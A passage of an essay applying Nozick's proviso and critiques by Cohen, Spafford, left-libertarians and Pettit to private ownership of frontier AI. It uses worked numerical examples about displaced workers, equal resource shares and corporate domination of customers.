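A patent deprives most people of nothing, since they would not have had the invention without the inventor. But it does deprive anyone who invents the same thing independently, so Nozick holds that independent inventors should be free to use and sell what they invent. This is hard to apply, because people who know of an invention rarely try to reinvent it, and those who do can hardly prove that they owed nothing to the original. He therefore suggests a time limit on patents, based on a rough estimate of how long others would have taken to make the discovery without knowing of it.

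One way to estimate the limit this rule would suggest for AI is to look at how far open-weight models trail closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the most capable open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. DeepSeek's R1 is open-weight, while Astra is closed. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index of general capability, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

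Suppose, purely for illustration, that others would have needed four months to match Astra. OpenAI released it on 3 September 2026, so the head start would run out in early January 2027. From then on, but not before, people whom OpenAI refuses could say that someone else would have supplied them, and a patent that still stopped others from making an equal model would leave them below the baseline.

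Nozick's rule depends on how long others would have taken without knowing about the invention. The lag measures something different, because open developers can see what the closed models do. They may also use distillation, which means training a model on another model's output. An article listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page is about whether they can compete that way. Without the closed models to learn from, they might have needed much longer than four months. But a closed competitor may match a model before any open one does, which would make the right limit shorter.

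The gap also varies a good deal around the average. Open models trailed by about seven months on Epoch's test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by nearly a factor of two. If that correction applied to Epoch's average, the limit would be closer to eight months. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. None of these figures measures how long others would take to reproduce a particular ability, such as Astra's ability to break out of a hardened browser.

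An open model can also match an older closed model without reaching the frontier. In June 2026, yaroslavvb calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that the open model GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index used for the comparison, but the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, already scored 60.

Another difficulty is that AI companies mostly rely on secrecy, which, unlike a patent, does not stop others from using an idea they think of themselves. If a company keeps its weights on its own servers, others are still free to train an equal model and publish it. Once they do, everyone has what they would have had anyway, and forcing the company to release its older model would add little. Nozick's rule would matter more for anything that stopped others from catching up, such as a patent on an essential training method.

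### Why a gain over common use is not enough

Cohen agrees with Nozick that the main question is whether an appropriation worsens others' situation, but he disagrees about what should count as worse. Suppose a man encloses a beach that had been open to all and charges a dollar a day. He keeps it so clean that every visitor would rather pay than have the old beach for free. His enclosure satisfies Nozick's proviso, and at first no one seems to have grounds for complaint.

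Cohen replies with a story about two people, A and B, who live off the same open land without getting in each other's way. A gets *m* bushels of wheat from it and B gets *n*. A then takes so much of the land that B can't live on the rest, and offers him a job. A organises the work well and output rises. B's wage is *n + p*, and A keeps *m + q*, where *p* is zero or more and *q* is greater than *p*. So B gets at least as much wheat as before, but A gains more than B does.

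Cohen compares this with common use and with what would have happened if B had taken the land instead. The last column uses invented numbers, where *m* and *n* are 10, *p* is 1, *q* is 5, and the further gains *r* and *s* are 2 each.

| Situation | A gets | B gets | Example (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A appropriates | *m + q* | *n + p* | 15, 11 |
| Common use continues | *m* | *n* | 10, 10 |
| B appropriates and organises as well as A | *m + p* | *n + q* | 11, 15 |
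| B appropriates and organises better than A | *m + q + r* | *n + p + s* | 17, 13 |
| B appropriates and cannot improve output | *m* | *n* | 10, 10 |

Under Nozick's proviso, only the row for common use matters. B gets 11 bushels instead of 10, so A may keep the land. But if B organises as well as A, he could have had 15 and has 11 only because A moved first. Perhaps B held back out of consideration for A. Cohen asks why B should have to accept first come, first served. If B is the better organiser, both would have more wheat with B in charge, yet the proviso still protects A's claim. It would do so even if A had no talent and paid B the same wage to design the improvements.

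Joint ownership is not in Cohen's table, but he discusses it straight afterwards. If A and B owned the land together from the start, A could not fence off any of it without B's consent, whatever he offered in return. B could refuse until A improved the terms. In the invented numbers, A's organising adds 6 bushels, and an even split would leave each of them with 13. (The difficulties that a veto creates are a separate matter.)

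Nozick therefore has to assume that the land began with no owners. Cohen complains that Nozick neither states this assumption nor argues for it. Otsuka lists other possible starting points, including common use, joint ownership, and a rule that lets people appropriate resources if they pay everyone else a share of the value. But Cohen's side has to argue for its starting point too. Nozick observes that anyone who believes a group owns a territory jointly must explain how its members came to have rights over it that outsiders lack.

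B's extra bushel therefore shows only that he is better off than under common use. If he had an equal claim to the land, A may have denied him most of what he was due and still left him with more than before. Similarly, an employer who pays less than the agreed wage wrongs a worker even if the worker would otherwise have had no job.

A's fence stopped B from taking the same land, so the objection to first come, first served applies to AI only where a head start shuts others out.

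Cohen also objects that when Nozick defends capitalism as a whole, he compares it only with unorganised common use and leaves out every organised alternative. Cohen cites the economist Hal Varian, who argued that certain socialist or widely shared forms of ownership could be more productive than capitalism, at least under some conditions. A critic of the AI companies can similarly argue that the right comparison is a publicly run laboratory, not the absence of frontier AI, even if the companies have not blocked anyone.

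### One appropriation or the whole system

Nozick sometimes defends a particular owner by pointing to the benefits of private property in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this inappropriate in a theory that otherwise judges individual acts. Spafford (2023), in *You Own Yourself and Nothing Else*, gives the example of a farmer who takes an open field to grow peanuts. Her neighbour used to enjoy the field and is allergic to peanuts, so the neighbour loses by this appropriation. But the neighbour gains so much from other people's farms that she is better off than she would be if nobody owned land. Nozick's proviso therefore allows the farmer to keep the field.

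Spafford finds this implausible. Suppose a surgeon saves a woman's life, and during the operation a nurse plants a small metal sphere in her chest. She is better off than she would have been without the operation, but that doesn't justify planting the sphere. Similarly, a child may be glad she had a birthday party even though a guest pushed cake in her face, but the party doesn't excuse what the guest did. Spafford argues that benefits cannot justify a harmful act just because someone has bundled the act with them.

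If a company's data centre leaves a village short of water, cheap medical advice from its AI models does not justify taking the water, because the company could have provided the advice without doing so. Similarly, if a developer uses an author's book without permission, it cannot justify this by listing the ways AI has benefited her. It would have to show that those benefits depended on using her book.

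Spafford compares people's situation with the nearest possible world in which the appropriator never existed. He assumes that in both worlds everyone respects whatever rights the others have, so that breaches don't distort the comparison. Under this test alone, a man who once cleaned sand out of a neighbour's house could later pour in a bucketful and point out that she is no worse off than if he had never existed. Spafford therefore amends the baseline to keep the earlier benefits and costs and remove only the man.

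Spafford also requires that an owner not be able to leave anyone worse off by giving up some of her rights and keeping others. Together these conditions are very hard to meet, because for nearly any natural resource, someone could have used it and gains nothing from the owner's improvements. He concludes that practically nobody has come to own natural resources. Most readers will take this conclusion as a reason to doubt the conditions, but Spafford accepts it.

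The same baseline can be surprisingly lenient when applied to an AI company. If we remove OpenAI from 2026, Google and Anthropic remain, and the translator would probably have lost her job to one of their models anyway. By this baseline, OpenAI has not made her worse off. The same reasoning applies to Google and Anthropic, so even if the industry as a whole had ruined her, no single company would be responsible. We could avoid this by removing all the companies at once, but we would then be judging a system again.

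The condition about giving up rights selectively is stricter on AI companies. Suppose a company sells access to every accountant in a town except one. That accountant may lose her clients and end up worse off than if the model had never existed. If Spafford's condition were extended from natural resources to models, it would count that loss. Nozick could treat it as ordinary competition from the other accountants.

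### The view that no proviso applies

Spafford notes that many libertarians reject the proviso as an arbitrary addition to their theory. *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Initial Acquisition* grants Cohen's claim that nobody can satisfy the proviso and defends the philosopher Jan Narveson's view that it should be dropped. It argues that Cohen conflates negative rights, which require others not to interfere, with positive rights, which require them to provide something. On Narveson's view, B was free to use the land while it was unowned, but he had no right that A leave any for him.

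The economist Murray Rothbard, quoted in Mises Wire, gave a related reason. He argued that nobody owned the land before the first settler arrived, because nobody had used or controlled it, so the world's population has no collective claim that the settler must respect.

If no proviso applies, we can judge an appropriation without a baseline, by asking only whether a company took something that somebody already owned. The authors' complaint would still stand, but the complaint about shutting out latecomers would not. This view is simple but hard to accept, because it implies that the owner of the only water hole could turn away dying travellers without violating their rights. It also doesn't explain why B, who agreed to nothing, should have a duty to keep off the land just because A has claimed it.

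Other libertarians want a different condition, such as the one Eric Mack based on self-ownership. Palomino Flores (2020) argues that Mack's condition does not answer Cohen, because a system of collective property could also satisfy it. Nozick's baseline has the same problem, as a numerical example shows.

### Four people and five outcomes

In this example, four people would each score 100 points for their material position in a world without frontier AI. The owner holds shares in an AI company. The user pays for the company's model and does her job better with it. The displaced worker lost his job to the model and now has a worse job, but he benefits from lower prices. The person abroad lives in a country that the benefits of AI have not reached.

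All the figures are invented. Under national public ownership, the state spreads more of the income among its citizens but gives nothing to foreigners. Under joint ownership, nobody builds the model unless all four agree, and if they do, they share the gains equally.

| Arrangement | Owner | User | Displaced worker | Person abroad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No frontier AI | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 400 |
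| Private control | 400 | 115 | 101 | 100 | 716 |
| National public ownership | 140 | 130 | 125 | 100 | 495 |
| Joint ownership, with agreement | 115 | 115 | 115 | 115 | 460 |
| Joint ownership, without agreement | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 400 |

Whether private control leaves anyone worse off depends on the row we subtract from it.

| Private control compared with | Owner | User | Displaced worker | Person abroad |
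|---|---|---|---|---|
| No frontier AI | +300 | +15 | +1 | 0 |
| National public ownership | +260 | −15 | −24 | 0 |
| Joint ownership, with agreement | +285 | 0 | −14 | −15 |
| Joint ownership, without agreement | +300 | +15 | +1 | 0 |

Under private control, nobody is worse off than in a world without frontier AI, though the person abroad has gained nothing. The user and the displaced worker are worse off than they would be under national public ownership. The displaced worker and the person abroad are worse off than if joint owners had reached a successful agreement, while the user is equally well off. If the joint owners would have failed to agree, nobody is worse off under private control.

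Private control has by far the largest total, so someone who cares only about the sum would choose it. But 300 of the 316 points it adds go to the owner, and the total doesn't address the displaced worker's complaint, which is about his own 24 points. The owner could give the worker and the user the 39 points they lose compared with public ownership and still have 361.

Anyone who defends private control by comparing it with a world without frontier AI has to apply the same test to the alternatives. National public ownership passes, since nobody in that row falls below 100, and joint ownership also passes. The test therefore gives no reason to prefer private control to either of them.

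A critic who demands that nobody be worse off than under any alternative has the opposite problem, because public and joint ownership fail that test. Public ownership leaves the owner 260 points worse off than private control does, and joint ownership with agreement leaves the user 15 points worse off than public ownership does. Cohen concludes that almost certainly every economic system would fail such a strong proviso, because some people will always do better under another system.

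One replacement he considers is the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which compares the worst-off position in each system, regardless of who occupies it. Joint ownership with agreement is best by that standard, because its lowest score is 115 and every other arrangement leaves somebody at 100. The principle doesn't require each person to do as well as they could have under any other system, so at least one system can satisfy it.

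Spafford's baseline has no row of its own, because it depends on what would have happened without this company. If nobody else would have built a model, the comparison is with the row of 100s. If another company would have built the same one, the user and the displaced worker would be about as well off as they are now. If the state would have built it instead, the company's existence has made both of them worse off.

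### Reasons for choosing one baseline over another

The baseline should fit the complaint. Someone who accuses a company of taking something should compare her situation with what it would have been if the company had left the thing alone. For a model made from open knowledge, that means a world without the model, and the displaced worker's 101 points are a good answer to this complaint. But he may instead be complaining that the law lets a few people control AI when it could do something else. Legislators choose among systems of ownership, so he should compare his situation with what it would be under the other systems they could have chosen. His complaint may then be against the legislators, and the company has not necessarily wronged him.

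The present situation is a poor baseline for judging a change of ownership. If nobody may end up worse off than now, whoever holds the 400 points can block every reform, however he got them. Nozick doesn't use this baseline to defend his own proposals. As *Locke + Nozick = Locke* (2016) observes, he doesn't claim that they would leave everyone better off than they are now.

Some alternatives deserve no weight because they would themselves wrong people. Cohen's example is a society in which everyone is the slave of the tallest person. The tallest person would be worse off in any other society, but that gives him no complaint. But critics of private control can't assume that the owner's 400 points are equally undeserved, and defenders can't assume that taking any of them would be theft. Either assumption would settle in advance whether private control is legitimate, which the comparison was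 supposed to help us decide.

An alternative also has to be feasible. National public ownership gives the displaced worker 125 points only if a state would have built a comparable model or could take over an existing one without ruining it. Nozick's point about new ideas applies here because a single public laboratory might reject a method that one of several competing companies would have tried. Joint ownership is harder to achieve because everyone must agree.

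Doubts about feasibility affect some complaints more than others. Suppose a state would have delivered only a fraction of the gains in the example. The user gains 15 points under private control instead of 30 under public ownership, so she is still worse off under private control if the state would have delivered more than half of those gains. The displaced worker gains 1 point instead of 25, so he is still worse off if it would have delivered more than a twenty-fifth. Under joint ownership, if the chance that the owners agree is *p*, each can expect 100 + 15*p* points. The displaced worker can then expect to do better than under private control only if *p* is above one in fifteen. The person abroad gains nothing from private control, so any chance of agreement would be an improvement for them.

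## Counting each person's material gains and losses

Suppose a worker earns $50,000 a year assessing insurance claims. His employer starts using an AI model instead, and the best job he can then find pays $42,000. AI also makes services such as legal and medical advice cheaper, which saves him $1,200 a year, so he ends up $6,800 a year worse off than before. Assume he would have kept his old wage if nobody had built frontier AI, so he is also $6,800 a year worse off than he would have been without it. A thousand of the insurer's customers each save $20 a year on their premiums, and nobody else gains or loses.

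The customers together gain $20,000, so the total rises by $13,200. We can judge this result by the total, or we can check whether each person has lost.

### Adding up or checking each person

Consequentialists hold that an act is right or wrong because of how good its results are. In the simplest version, we add up everyone's gains and losses, so the savings of 340 customers cancel the worker's loss. An advantage of this view is that it allows useful inventions, almost all of which cost somebody money. If everyone who lost money could block an invention, we would have neither railways nor electric light. A more careful consequentialist would give extra weight to a dollar lost by someone who badly needs it. The worker's $6,800 might then outweigh a thousand savings that the customers barely notice, but his loss would still be weighed against the total of other people's gains.

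A proviso can't be met by adding up gains and losses across people, because it states what an owner owes each person in return for that person's duty to keep off the property. The customers' savings give the worker no reason to accept that duty. Vallentyne makes a similar point about rights in general in *Left-Libertarianism* (2012). Someone who assaults a woman owes her an apology and compensation, and can't fulfil that duty by being generous to her neighbours.

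Checking each person separately has a drawback too. In *Left-Libertarianism as a Promising Form of Liberal Egalitarianism*, Vallentyne treats people's rights over their own bodies as absolute, so it is unjust to injure one person slightly to save millions of lives. He admits that this is very hard to accept, but replies that decent people would go ahead anyway and would still owe the injured person compensation. Most readers will prefer the view that rights give way when enough is at stake. They can still agree that compensation is owed, since a large benefit to others may justify harming someone but does not compensate that person.

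Economists often use a compromise named after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, which counts a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. The insurer's customers could give the worker the $6,800 he lost and keep $13,200. But the test doesn't require them to pay, and if they don't, he is still $6,800 worse off.

In *Libertarianism and the Justice of a Basic Income*, Vallentyne, like Spafford, judges each owner separately rather than the whole system of property. This affects which gains we may subtract from a person's losses. Suppose one company's model took over the worker's job and another company's model gives him cheap legal advice. If we judged each company separately, we could not subtract the advice's $1,200 value from the $8,000 loss the first company caused him. We could do so only by judging the industry as a whole, which would put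 his net loss at $6,800.

So under a proviso, the customers' gains can't cancel the worker's loss. But a proviso may not protect his wage. Nozick's doesn't, and some of Nozick's critics think a proviso should instead protect an equal share of the world's resources.

### What an equal share would be

Vallentyne compares Nozick's proviso to paying each person a reservation price, the lowest sum that would leave them indifferent to the appropriation. When a resource becomes much more valuable in private hands, the first claimant keeps nearly all of the extra value. Left-libertarians agree with Nozick that people own themselves, but they think this rule is far too generous to whoever arrives first. They replace it with an equal-share proviso, which requires an appropriator to leave, or pay for, an equally valuable share for everyone else.

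Steiner (2009), in *Left Libertarianism and the Ownership of Natural Resources*, proposes that everyone who owns natural resources pay their value into a fund, ultimately a global one, from which each person in the world draws an equal portion. He singles out natural resources because nobody can make anything without them. A chair is made of timber from a forest, so a title to the chair is only as valid as the title to the forest. In his view, the payment is compensation rather than charity, because people who hold more than an equal share have shut others out of things they would have been equally free to use.

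Vallentyne (2013), in *Peter Vallentyne's Reply to Eric Mack*, suggests valuing a share by auction or by the price at which supply meets demand in a suitable free market. He counts only what the resource is worth unimproved. If four people live on an island whose bare land would rent for $400 a year, each person's share is $100. A woman who holds bare land that would rent for $250 a year owes the others $150 a year, but she may keep everything she earns by farming it well.

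In *How to be a Libertarian without being Inegalitarian*, Otsuka (2006) lets people acquire unowned resources only if everyone else can still acquire an equally advantageous share. Shares are equally advantageous when they allow each person to reach the same level of welfare, which shares of equal value may not do. Someone with a disability that makes life more expensive would therefore get more land than a healthy neighbour. Otsuka equalises opportunities rather than results, so if Adrian and Bruce start with equal shares and equal abilities, and Adrian works while Bruce lies on the beach, Bruce has no claim on what Adrian saves.

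Forcing the talented to work for others would conflict with their ownership of themselves, but Otsuka argues that they could support others without being forced. He imagines an island where the disabled own the beaches and the able-bodied own the farmland. The farmers want to swim, so they trade food for access. The disabled could live as well as the farmers, and nobody has to force the farmers to help. Otsuka recognises that this works only if the farmers want something that the disabled own. A review in Mises Review objects that the scheme leaves talented people with a feeble kind of self-ownership, since someone who owned everything beyond what others need to survive could practically command them. In Otsuka's scheme, the talented would also hold land, and any improvements they made to it, only for life.

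Vallentyne prefers Otsuka's version to Steiner's. He argues that equal shares of land still allow some people to have wonderful prospects and others miserable ones, because of their genes or childhoods. He also thinks a proviso that guaranteed everyone only a decent share would be too weak, because one person could take enormous wealth and leave the rest with just enough. But under the duty he defends, people who take no more than their share owe nothing, even if others are badly off for some other reason.

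The duty can also change after someone acquires a thing. Vallentyne imagines two people who divide the world fairly between them. Ten years later two more people appear, through nobody's choice, and the division is no longer fair. On this view, a company that bought nearly worthless land for a data centre could owe more as the land's value rose, even if it did nothing wrong in buying it.

Vallentyne argues that no human being made the earth, so being first to claim part of it is a poor reason for keeping all the benefit. Eric Mack, writing in Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Symposium on Libertarianism and Land* (2012), denies that anyone has a natural, equal right to raw materials. He could accept that nobody made the earth and still ask why this gives everybody an equal claim to it, rather than no claim until they use it. Vallentyne's argument weakens the first claimant's case for taking everything,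 but it justifies equal shares only when combined with a further belief in equality, which he openly holds.

### What would count in an AI system

For Steiner and Vallentyne, land, minerals and water in their natural state clearly count as natural resources. So do energy sources such as wind or unextracted gas, but a power station does not. An AI model is an artifact, like a chair, so its owner would owe no more than the natural resources used to make it were worth.

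The sums might be small for AI. Vallentyne cites an estimate that the annual rent of natural resources in developed countries is 15 to 20 percent of output. This figure covers the whole economy and includes value that public roads and policing add to a location. Suppose an AI company has an income of $10 billion a year and uses natural resources that would rent for $10 million. If it paid the whole rent into a global fund, each of the world's 8 billion people would get about an eighth of a cent. Under Otsuka's view, people with poor opportunities might get more of the $10 million, but the total would be the same.

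Counting inherited knowledge could make the company's payment much larger. According to a critic writing on Econlib, the economist Herbert Simon attributed at least 90 percent of rich countries' output to a shared inheritance that includes accumulated knowledge. Simon therefore thought a flat income tax of 70 percent would leave earners with three times what they were due. If 90 percent applied to the AI company, its payment would rise from $10 million to $9 billion, or a little over a dollar for each person in the world.

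But we can't get this result just by adding knowledge to the list of resources. Under Vallentyne's method, a share is worth the price that supply and demand would set for it. Training on a published theorem leaves it available to everyone, so an auction of the right to use it would raise nothing. Simon's figure measures how much knowledge contributes to output, which is different from the amount of a scarce thing that one person keeps from others, the quantity an equal-share proviso measures.

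The usual argument for sharing natural resources, that no human being created them, doesn't extend to knowledge either. *Libertarian Theories of Intergenerational Justice* (Steiner and Vallentyne 2009) treats abandoned artifacts, such as the estate of a monk who gives up all earthly possessions, like natural resources. A left-libertarian could argue that old books and discoveries that nobody owns any longer are similar. This would bring them under the proviso, but it still wouldn't give them a scarcity price.

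Steiner and Vallentyne also mention broader versions, which compare people's opportunities to use all external resources, including manufactured ones. An AI company could then owe something because others lacked access to computers or models, but it could owe less if it left people with better tools than they would otherwise have had. These versions fit AI better than a tax on bare land does, but they are far removed from the idea that nobody made the earth.

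### Fried's objection

The legal scholar Barbara Fried (2004), in *Left-Libertarianism*, argues that this freedom to redraw the list is a fault in the whole approach. Some writers in the tradition share out only land and other tangible resources. Others add language, art and science, inheritances, working markets, or even the habit of hard work. Steiner later included the genetic information that parents pass on. Fried asks what is left for individuals to own once talent and effort are both part of the common stock.

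She finds ownership of oneself just as hard to define. Herman Melville owned his mind and the paper he wrote *Moby Dick* on, but that doesn't settle whether a stranger may parody the book or print copies two hundred years later. Her example predates today's AI, but the same difficulty arises when we ask whether a company may train a model on a novel. We can't tell which uses of a thing its owner may forbid just from knowing that they own it, so somebody has to decide.

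Fried also objects that how these theories raise money is inconsistent with how they spend it. Left-libertarians won't tax talented people more heavily for being talented, because they hold that people own their talents. Yet many of them would give a larger share of the proceeds to people with fewer talents. Fried asks why unequal talents justify giving more to some people if they can't justify taking more from others. She concludes that left-libertarians are really relying on fairness, and that they are ordinary egalitarians using libertarian language.

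In *Why Left-Libertarianism Is Not Incoherent, Indeterminate, or Irrelevant*, Vallentyne, Steiner and Otsuka reply that self-ownership has a firm core, which forbids others to use your body without your permission. They concede that it leaves open how much compensation people may claim when someone violates their rights. They treat the sharing of natural resources as a second, independent principle, so they see nothing odd in using fairness to divide the proceeds. They also deny that they are disguising any egalitarianism, and describe some of their number as "proud, card-carrying liberal egalitarians". In *Left-libertarianism, once more* (2005), Fried repeats both of her main charges.

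The reply works for bodies, and it makes the dispute over the label seem unimportant. It doesn't help much with AI. In the example above, a company's payment ranged from $10 million to $9 billion depending on what we counted, and we can't use self-ownership to decide which figure is right. Someone who wants the higher figure needs a separate reason, such as the debt that Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think developers owe for using shared knowledge.

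### Prices, jobs and access

Nozick's version of the proviso concerns whether anyone has become worse off, so evidence about what has happened to people bears on it more directly. The clearest gain is in price. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* tracked the lowest price of running a model that matched GPT-3.5, OpenAI's 2022 model, on a standard test of general knowledge. That price fell from $20 per million tokens (pieces of text, usually shorter than a word) in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. Customers' bills haven't fallen as fast, because customers tend to switch to stronger models and give them longer tasks.

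Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*, estimated what American users gained from generative AI in 2024. They offered people money to give it up for a month and inferred an average value of $98. For about 82 million adult users over twelve months, this came to roughly $97 billion. The estimate is uncertain because people may not know what they would miss, and it is already two years old. The total also doesn't show who is worse off overall. The displaced claims assessor gains about the average, nearly $1,200 a year, from cheaper services, and he is still much worse off.

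The evidence of losses is strongest for young workers. In August 2026 Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford reported that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The first version of their study, a year earlier, found a relative decline of 13 percent in records from the payroll company ADP. The new version's title nevertheless begins "No Widespread Displacement". In September 2026 Wu found no spike in graduate unemployment.

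These findings can both be true. Suppose 1,000 young people would have gone into exposed jobs, but employers hire only 810 of them and the other 190 find work elsewhere. Employment in the exposed jobs is 19 percent lower, yet nobody is unemployed. The 190 may still have lost something, because their new jobs may pay less or teach them less. A loss like the claims assessor's would not appear in unemployment figures at all. But we can't infer from a gap between groups that AI caused all of it, or how much any individual lost. Employers may have cut junior hiring for other reasons that affected the same occupations.

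Other people have neither lost a job nor gained a tool. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh report that two billion people have no internet access and that one person in ten lives on less than the equivalent of $3 a day. People without a connection can't use an AI service directly, but they may benefit if it helps someone develop a medicine or forecast a flood. Compared with a world without frontier AI, most of them have probably gained or lost little, so they would have no complaint under Nozick's proviso.

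Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, and that a mere opportunity to benefit is not enough. One of their arguments appeals to human rights. If a technology is the only way, or the best feasible way, to protect someone's life or health, that person's claim can override the owner's right to withhold it. They accept that AI doesn't yet meet this condition in most of its uses, and that the argument loses its force once people's basic needs are met. So it supports a claim to a life-saving diagnosis much better than a claim to an equal share of an AI company's profits.

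### What private control adds

None of these figures measures the effect of private control. The fall in prices, the benefit to users and the gap in young people's employment show what happens when AI spreads through an economy where companies own it. A state laboratory that built the same models and let employers use them might have caused much the same losses. Many of the two billion people without the internet lacked it before frontier AI existed, and changing who owns the models would not connect them.

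The claims assessor's case shows how much the two effects can differ. The table adds two invented public laboratories. One releases the same model at the same time but charges less for it. The other introduces the model slowly enough for him to retrain and find a job as good as his old one.

| Situation | Wage | Saved on services | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No frontier AI | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
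| Private control | $42,000 | $1,200 | $43,200 |
| Public laboratory, lower prices | $42,000 | $1,500 | $43,500 |
| Public laboratory, slower introduction | $50,000 | $400 | $50,400 |

Private control of AI costs him $6,800 compared with a world without AI. It costs him only $300 compared with the laboratory that merely charges less, because he would have lost the other $6,500 anyway. Compared with the slower laboratory, it costs him $7,200. But if a public laboratory replaced him just as quickly with a worse model that saved him only $700 on services, private control would leave him $500 better off.

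To isolate the effect of control, a researcher would need cases where control of a model varies but its abilities stay the same. The release of an open-weight model as good as a closed one is a promising case. If prices then drop sharply, the closed company had probably been charging extra because it could exclude others from the model. If prices barely move, competition had probably already removed most of that extra charge. Open models have recently trailed closed ones by only a few months, so high prices for a given ability may not last long, though customers may pay again for each new advance. A researcher could also compare security teams that got early access to Astra's cyber capabilities in OpenAI's staged release with similar teams that had to wait.

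Comparing exposed jobs with unexposed ones would reveal little about the effects of how quickly companies release models, which such studies don't try to measure. If competition makes companies release models sooner than a public body would, the effect reaches workers and customers at the same time, and there is no unaffected group to compare them with. Pace may be the largest material difference that private control makes, and it is also the hardest to measure.

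### Losing to a competitor

Even a loss that private control caused need not be a wrong. The claims assessor lost his job because his employer found a cheaper way to get the work done, as employers did long before AI. If this kind of competition wrongs people, then almost every new shop wrongs the owners of competing shops nearby.

Fried's account of property law shows why the harm alone can't settle the matter. Nearly every use of property sets back someone's interests. A meat-rendering plant spoils the neighbours' air, but a law against it would frustrate the landowner's plans. Fried traces the point back to John Stuart Mill, who thought that harm to others gives society a reason to consider interfering, but that it should interfere only if this would do more good than harm. We therefore need a reason to protect some interests and not others.

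There is a good reason to leave a job exposed to competition. If the assessor had a right to keep his employer's custom, the employer would need his permission to buy a machine, and customers would need it to move to a cheaper insurer. He has also benefited from this rule all his life. His clothes are cheap because machines replaced weavers, and he never thought he owed the weavers' descendants anything. The equal-share theories don't protect his job either. Steiner would compensate people for their share of nature, which doesn't include losses that come from other people's choices. An AI company that held too much land would owe the assessor a payment, but it would owe the same payment to a neighbour who kept her job.

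The strongest reply is that AI may not remain ordinary competition. The weaver's children could work in offices, and the village baker could learn to make cakes. If AI systems came to do most paid work better and more cheaply than people, displaced workers would have no comparable work to move to, and the argument that the same rule benefits them as consumers would be much weaker. That hasn't happened yet. The 19 percent gap concerns the youngest workers in the most exposed jobs, and Wu's finding suggests that graduates are still finding work. But defenders of private control can't assume that a rule that was fair to weavers will stay fair however capable machines become.

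Competition does not excuse every loss. If the employer had promised the assessor ten more years of work, it broke that promise. If a developer trained the model on manuals the assessor wrote, without his permission, he has the same complaint as other authors whose work was used that way. A company that bought all its rivals to raise prices would need a better defence than having won customers.

In the ordinary case, the assessor has a better complaint against the legislators, who could ask the public to use part of its gains from competition to compensate those who lose from it. Charging each of the insurer's thousand customers $6.80 would cover the assessor's whole loss and still leave each customer $13.20 better off.

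## Judging power over people who are no poorer

Suppose one company's AI model handles most of the paperwork in a country. It fills in tax returns, explains hospital letters and drafts job applications. The service is cheap and accurate, and the company has never cut off a customer without good reason. Everyone is better off than they would be without AI, and no public laboratory would have served them better. But the contract lets the company stop serving any or all of its customers at any time.

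These customers have no complaint on any of the material comparisons. The hospital clerk who read his neighbour's file wronged her without making her materially worse off, but he did something to her, whereas this company has so far only provided a good service. A critic who says the company wrongs its customers has to find the fault in the power itself or in how the company came to hold it.

### Living by someone else's leave

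A Roman slave with an indulgent master might do much as he pleased, but only because the master allowed it. The philosopher Philip Pettit builds a theory of freedom on this relationship. Pettit (2026) holds in *Domination and Subordination* that one agent interferes in another's choice by removing an option, replacing it (for instance by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. An agent dominates someone in a choice if it has the power to interfere more or less at will, even if it never does. Pettit's example is an employer who could fire staff for their political opinions but lets them say what they like at election time. Prospect's *Just Freedom* recounts another of his examples, Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, whose husband lets her do whatever she likes, though he has the power to stop her.

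Pettit defends this definition against two others in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*. Thomas Hobbes thought people were unfree only if something stopped them from doing what they wanted. But then a prisoner could free himself by learning to like prison. Isaiah Berlin avoided this by requiring every option to be open, including those a person doesn't want. Pettit objects that someone else may still have the power to close any option at will. Anyone who takes an option then does so with that person's permission, so freedom also requires that nobody have this power.

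Pettit applies this only to basic liberties, the choices that matter most for living well in a particular society and that everyone can exercise at once, such as communicating, moving house and making contracts. If it applied to every choice, any shopkeeper who could refuse a customer would dominate her. Which choices count as basic liberties depends partly on technology. Pettit thinks people need only enough protection to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

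Under this test, the paperwork company's power to close the whole service gives an individual customer little reason to defer to it, because no firm would shut a profitable business to punish one person. Its power to close a single account is more worrying. A journalist who needs the model for her work has a reason to hesitate to criticise the company, even if it has never punished a critic. On Pettit's account, the company dominates her even if she has never thought of the danger.

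A defender can answer that the company only gave the journalist an extra option. Pettit accepts that an offer people can refuse doesn't make them less free, since they keep the option they had before. When the model first appeared, she could still do her paperwork by hand. But suppose the tax office then stopped accepting paper forms, and editors came to expect the output of someone with an AI model. She has lost her old option, so the company can now take away something she can't replace. The domination began when her alternatives disappeared, which the company may not have intended.

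Even then, a company that dominates people wrongs them only if it breaches a duty. Pettit addresses many of his demands to the state, which should protect citizens from one another. The company has a duty of its own only if it can reasonably give up its power to act at will. Often it could, because a contract that promised notice, reasons and an appeal to an outside arbitrator would leave the business intact. A company that refuses such terms to people who can't leave plausibly wrongs them, because it keeps a power over them that it doesn't need.

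Pettit's paper replies to Niko Kolodny, who thinks the deeper complaint is about ranking below another person. Kolodny holds that only human beings who have a real relationship with each other can rank above or below one another, and that ranking an individual below an organisation is a category mistake. On his view, a customer could be subordinate to Musk or Zuckerberg, but not to OpenAI, and hardly to a billionaire who has never dealt with her. Pettit's account fits companies better because it allows that an organisation can dominate people.

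### Whether one person's act can bind everyone

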